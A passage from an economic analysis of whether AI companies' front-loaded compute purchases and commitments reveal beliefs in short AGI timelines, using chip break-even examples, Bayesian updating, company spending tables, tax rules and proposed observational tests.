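B × [Ω(new p) / Ω(old p)]^(1/(1 − α))

where

Ω(p) = 1 − p + p × F^(1 − α)

*B* is the size of a productivity jump that has already happened, *p* is the chance of another jump next year, *F* is the size of that possible jump, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. (The paper gives both jumps the same size, but they can differ.) Suppose α is one third. If AI has already become 2.7 times as productive, companies want 2.7 times as much capital. They also want 2.7 times as much capital if AI has not improved but they see a 26% chance of a tenfold jump next year. Companies responding to present demand can therefore spend the same amount as companies with short timelines.

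Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* called such spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but noted that the calculation needs several further assumptions, including one about market power.

### When timelines change the decision

Suppose again that the $100 chip would earn $150 in the year AGI arrives. A company with a three-year median timeline should buy now if the chip would earn more than about $10 in an ordinary year, and a company with a ten-year median should buy now if it would earn more than about $31. Since both should buy above that range and wait below it, an early purchase can indicate the shorter timeline only if the chip would earn between about $10 and $31 in an ordinary year.

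Even very long timelines do not change the upper limit much. It is $35 for a 20-year median and $36 for a 30-year median, and a company that gives AGI no chance should still buy if the chip earns more than $39. So the claim that hyperscalers would not invest this much if AGI were decades away is wrong whenever ordinary business pays well enough.

The table shows how the range moves when one input changes.

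| Change to the example | A company with a three-year median buys if ordinary use earns more than | A company with a ten-year median buys if ordinary use earns more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $31 |
| Chip earns $60 when AGI arrives | $34 | $37 |
| Chip earns $300 when AGI arrives | Nothing | $20 |
| Price-performance doubles in a year | $30 | $48 |
| Computing power costs the same in a year | Nothing | Nothing |

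The last row matters most for 2026. If buyers expect a shortage to keep prices flat for a year, both companies should buy now, no matter how much the chip earns in ordinary use.

Assessing real buyers' decisions requires counting everything they pay for, not just the chip. Dylan Patel's figure of $1.40 an hour for an H100, less about $0.10 for electricity, is equivalent to roughly $45,000 paid up front, assuming 10% interest over five years. That covers the chip, its share of the server, network and building, and some maintenance.

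The break-even value is lower for the whole installation than for the chip because the building does not go out of date. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that computing hardware makes up about 68% of the total cost. If the hardware has to earn $39 per $100 in its first year and the site only has to cover its $9 of interest, the average is about $29. The AGI windfall is also spread over more capital, which brings it to about $112 per $100. With these figures, timelines change the decision if ordinary use earns between $8 and $24 per $100, which corresponds to an H100 rent of about $0.50 to $1.30 an hour.

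| What the owner charges | Yearly earnings per $100 of full capital cost | With a three-year median | With a ten-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 an hour for an H100 | $12 | Buys | Waits |
| $1 an hour for an H100 | $18 | Buys | Waits |
| $2 an hour for an H100 | $37 | Buys | Buys |
| $2.95 an hour for an H100 that is idle a fifth of the time | $44 | Buys | Buys |
| $10 million a year per megawatt | $21 | Buys | Waits |
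| $15 million a year per megawatt | $33 | Buys | Buys |

The first two rents are what Patel would expect if new chips were plentiful, and the next two are rents from 2024 and November 2026. At the rents people actually paid, a company with a ten-year median should have bought too. The last two rows use Patel's range for the price of compute in 2026, Epoch AI's cost of $44 billion per gigawatt and electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour. They suggest that a cloud company renting at the low end of that range was in the zone where timelines matter. (Rubin chips cost more per gigawatt, but they also do more work per watt and should rent for more.)

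Labs were probably further from that zone than cloud companies were. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, more than three times the top of Patel's price range. A lab in that position should want more compute even if it expects AGI in 2050.

Orders for later years could be better evidence of a company's timelines. A company that orders chips for 2029 has to forecast rents in 2029, when a larger supply of chips may have pushed rents back down to the range where timelines affect the decision to buy early. But to infer the company's timelines from such an order, an observer also has to guess what rents the company expects.

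### How much early buying should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company has short timelines. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it front-loads its purchases. If it has long timelines, it may still front-load for other reasons, with a probability of 70%. When the observer sees the company buying early, the probability of short timelines becomes

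(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 56%

The figures of 90% and 70% are made up, but they should be close during a shortage, when nearly everyone has a reason to buy early. If chips were plentiful and rents were $1 an hour, only 20% of companies with long timelines might buy early. The same purchase would then raise the observer's estimate to 82%.

Early buying by several companies is not much better evidence of a belief in short timelines than early buying by one, because the companies face the same shortage and watch one another's orders. If five companies decided independently, their purchases would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 78%.

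Buyers who believe in short timelines may be wrong, so early buying can be weak evidence that AGI is near. Suppose buyers are good forecasters, so that 80% of them have short timelines if AGI is near and 40% do if it is not. The probability that a buyer front-loads is then 86% if AGI is near and 78% if it is not. An observer who began with a 50% belief that AGI is near should raise it to 52%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, treats investment as an implicit forecast that deserves some weight because the companies are risking their own money. It also warns that the biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest predictions about AGI, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. A few very rich companies may also spend this much partly because they have few equally attractive investments.

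### Stated timelines and purchases at four companies

If timelines drive purchases, the companies that expect AGI soonest should buy most aggressively. The table compares what four companies have said about AGI timelines with their promised spending, which is divided by annual revenue to adjust for company size.

| Company | Stated view of timelines | Commitments or plans | Multiple of annual revenue |
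|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was one to three years | About $895 billion committed | 13 |
| OpenAI | AGI is its founding aim, and Sam Altman described a "gentle singularity" in June 2025 | About $600 billion of compute spending planned by 2030 | 30 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg cited forecasts from a few years to seven or more, and prepares for the earliest | More than $800 billion committed | 3 |
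| Microsoft | Satya Nadella did not expect AGI any time soon | $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun in March 2026 | 0.6 |

The order roughly matches, with the two labs far ahead of Meta and Microsoft last. Meta's total is from 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), and Microsoft's leases are from the Wachters' paper. Microsoft's true multiple is higher, because the lease figure excludes its orders for chips, energy and other equipment.

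But growth explains much of the pattern. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate for a year, its commitments would be 2.8 times its revenue. Meta's revenue grew 26% over the year, according to Gerut, and another year of similar growth would reduce its multiple to 2.5. A fast-growing company has to reserve more capacity relative to its present size, whatever its leaders think about AGI. Anthropic's growth may slow, but so far different timelines aren't needed to explain why it has committed so much more than Meta relative to its size.

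OpenAI's multiple is the least reliable because it divides planned spending, not signed contracts, by revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Other totals include Altman's earlier $1.4 trillion and a $500 billion infrastructure plan cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so it would be unwise to infer a timeline from any one total.

Companies outside the table weaken the match further. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations at the end of September, more in total than either Anthropic or Meta. Amazon planned to spend the most in 2026, about $220 billion. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and the October count was zero for both Google and Amazon. Both companies' capital spending had more than doubled in a year, while Meta's had risen by 80%.

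Executives' silence about AGI is weak evidence that they expect long timelines, since they may avoid the word in front of investors. But Amazon gave an ordinary business reason for its plans. It expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity had come now.

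Anthropic's statements are better evidence of its beliefs than its compute orders are. Mowshowitz read its S-1 filing and concluded that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. This deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in an S-1. However, the statement is about strategy and doesn't give a date for AGI.

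### Other reasons to buy early

The simplest alternative explanation for early buying is current demand. Microsoft reported that by June 2026 its business customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future revenue, and it expected to record about 30% of that within a year. A company with that many orders needs new data centres even if AI stops improving.

But the demand a cloud company is meeting now may come from a lab that is buying early. Microsoft's contracted revenue had grown 84% over the year, or 25% excluding OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the increase. Microsoft can build for OpenAI without sharing OpenAI's timelines, as long as it trusts OpenAI to pay. To find out who is betting on AGI, an observer can therefore look at who would bear the loss if the compute turned out to be unnecessary.

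Expected price rises are another reason to buy early, whatever the buyer believes about AGI. Higher prices also inflate the spending totals that observers use. Hood said that the $41 billion Microsoft spent in the June quarter included the effect of higher component prices. If prices rise by a fifth and a company buys the same equipment, its spending rises by a fifth even if its beliefs haven't changed.

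Because memory and advanced chips are scarce, a company that expects only steady growth may also order more than it will need next year to keep its place with suppliers. That would explain early reservations and deposits, but not why buyers would leave many chips idle after delivery.

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* attributes the spending to rivalry. In its thought experiment, the owner of the world's only AI company knows that AI will matter as much as the internet, but would still take time to earn some revenue first, see how new cooling systems perform and build power stations in the right places. Real cloud companies, by contrast, are defending a business that Sequoia valued at $250 billion a year. When Microsoft expands, Amazon has a reason to expand too, and a shortage of land and electricity makes both move faster. Smaller companies fear that they will never get another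 chance.

Microsoft's pause in 2025 is a problem for the rivalry explanation, because Microsoft stepped back while its rivals took over its sites. Rivalry evidently does not force every company to match the others, but it is still a good explanation of why those rivals wanted the sites immediately.

The RAND study mentions a different kind of rivalry, in which a company invests because a competitor reaching transformative AI first would be catastrophic. That reason depends on AGI having some chance of arriving soon, so buying for that reason partly reflects a belief about timelines. If companies are competing for ordinary cloud customers, their purchases are not evidence of what they believe about AGI. Total spending looks the same in both cases, but a company that mainly fears losing the race to AGI should put more of its compute into research and less into serving customers.

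The last common explanation for early buying is tax. A 2025 US law lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from taxable profit in the first year, instead of spreading the deduction over several. The US tax authority confirmed in guidance, IRS (2026), that the rule is permanent and covers property acquired after January 19, 2025. The deduction makes chips cheaper after tax, but because the rule is permanent, it gives companies no reason to buy this year instead of next.

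In the chip example, a $100 chip costs $79 after the deduction at the 21% federal tax rate, and the $67 needed to match it next year falls to $53. Tax also takes 21% of what the chip earns in the meantime. Since the costs and earnings all fall by the same proportion, the break-even first-year value before tax is still $39. This assumes that the company has enough taxable profit to use the deduction in both years.

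The previous law gave buyers more reason to hurry because it allowed a special first-year deduction only through 2026 (EY, 2026). Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Notice* (2026) confirms that the new law removed both the expiry date and the gradual reduction that preceded it, so buyers no longer have to act before the benefit disappears. The deduction can still increase total investment and leave profitable companies with more cash to spend.

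### Observations that would say more

Better evidence would come from choices that companies with short and long timelines should make differently even during a shortage.

| Observation | What short timelines predict | What long timelines predict | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for delivery this year over next | Buyers pay more than a year's ordinary earnings would justify | Buyers pay roughly what a year's ordinary earnings justify | No price series by delivery date |
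| Purchases shortly before a better chip | Some buyers take the old chip even if it earns little at first | Buyers wait unless the old chip earns a lot at once | Quarterly sales estimates to the end of 2025 |
| Spending on chips compared with sites | More goes on chips that can start work soon | More goes on land, buildings and power, with chips later | Partial figures from Alphabet and Microsoft |
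| Orders after a company revises its timeline | Orders change noticeably | Orders hardly change | No dated internal forecasts |
| Renting out chips for years at a fixed price | Owners refuse or demand a high rent | Owners accept the market rent | Scattered contracts |

In the chip example, if the chip earns $30 in an ordinary year, a company with a three-year median timeline should pay up to $116 to have it now instead of buying its equivalent for $67 next year. A company with a ten-year median should pay only up to $99. The gap is large enough to see in actual prices, but a company with long timelines would also pay $116 if the chip earned $48 in an ordinary year. The premium for early delivery is therefore evidence of short timelines only if the rent the chip could earn this year is also known.

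Chip makers don't publish prices for different delivery dates, and Anthropic has not published the premium it pays for short-term compute. Analysts could eventually use futures prices for compute to help estimate the ordinary rent the market expects, then compare that with what a particular company pays.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $42.6 billion on H100s and H200s in the second half of 2024. Nvidia had already announced its next generation, Blackwell, and the Blackwell-based GB200 went on to offer about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar. GB200 sales began in the fourth quarter and reached $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The earlier purchases could suggest that buyers thought AGI was too close to wait six months for better hardware.

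The numbers do not support the view that early buying shows a belief in short timelines. With so large an improvement six months away, an H100 had to earn about $50 per $100 of its price during the wait to justify buying it immediately. At a rent of $2 an hour, it would have earned about $18. Including the chance of AGI within those six months raises the $18 to $25 with a three-year median timeline and to $20 with a ten-year median. Both are well below $50, so on price and timing alone, companies with either timeline should have waited.

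Buyers of H100s and H200s probably chose them because they could not get enough GB200s, or because their customers would not wait. They switched quickly once Nvidia could deliver Blackwell in quantity. Spending on H100s and H200s fell from $23.0 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A similar test for late 2026, just before Rubin arrives in large numbers, will require newer sales estimates.

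The split between spending on chips and on sites is easier to observe. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that in the third quarter of 2026 about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Short-lived equipment made up roughly two thirds of Microsoft's spending in the June quarter. Both shares are close to the 68% implied by Epoch AI's cost estimates, so both companies seem to be building sites and filling them at an ordinary rate.

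That is hard to reconcile with a desperate rush for chips, but the measure has flaws. A fast-growing company pays for buildings before it fills them, which lowers the share of its spending that goes to chips even if it believes in short timelines. Microsoft's short-lived equipment includes ordinary processors for non-AI work, and some leased buildings do not count as capital spending.

Meta's leases are also ambiguous evidence. 金融界 reported that slightly under half of Meta's commitments are data centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments lasting up to 30 years. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will start leasing one large site in Texas in 2028 and another in Louisiana in 2029. Both leases start too late to help develop AGI if it arrives in 2027. But Meta would still want data centres after AGI, so a 30-year lease does not mean it expects to wait 30 years for AGI.

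The most direct test would be whether a company changes its orders when its timelines change. If its median AGI forecast moves from three years to five, the expected first-year value of the $100 chip falls by $9, compared with only about $1 if the forecast moves from ten years to twelve. A company whose purchases depend on short timelines should therefore visibly change its orders after a two-year revision, unless other demand keeps it buying.

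Cahn came closest to applying this test, and his evidence points the other way. He noted that prominent AI researchers became less confident about early AGI during 2025 while companies ordered more compute. This surprised him, but it would be expected if something other than AGI timelines was driving the orders. But his evidence is limited. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who forecast "a decade of agents", does not order chips for a hyperscaler, and Altman's "gentle singularity" describes how AGI might feel, not when it will come.

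Surveys also don't show whether companies buy early because they expect AGI soon. According to the RAND study, the median date AI researchers gave for machines that can match humans moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. By the Wachters' figures, the five companies' spending fell from $155 billion to $150 billion between those years, then rose 51% in 2024. The rise might be a delayed response to shorter timelines, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave companies both a product to sell and a reason to expect faster progress. Separating the effect of shorter timelines from that of having a product to sell would require a company's own dated forecasts and its orders by delivery year, and no company publishes both.

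The last observation in the table concerns owners who rent out their chips. An owner who signs a long fixed-price contract gives any AGI windfall to the tenant. In the chip example, the expected windfall in the coming year is $25 with a three-year median timeline and $8 with a ten-year one. An owner with short timelines should ask for a much higher rent, keep the chips, or insist on the right to take them back.

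The known contracts are mixed evidence. CoreWeave and Google have rented out chips for years at a time, while SpaceX kept the right to take its capacity back and Zuckerberg did not want to sell all of Meta's capacity. CoreWeave's contracts are the hardest to interpret, because it has no leading AI model of its own and needs long contracts to borrow. Google could have kept its chips for its own models, so renting them out for five years is better evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon, or that it prefers guaranteed rent.
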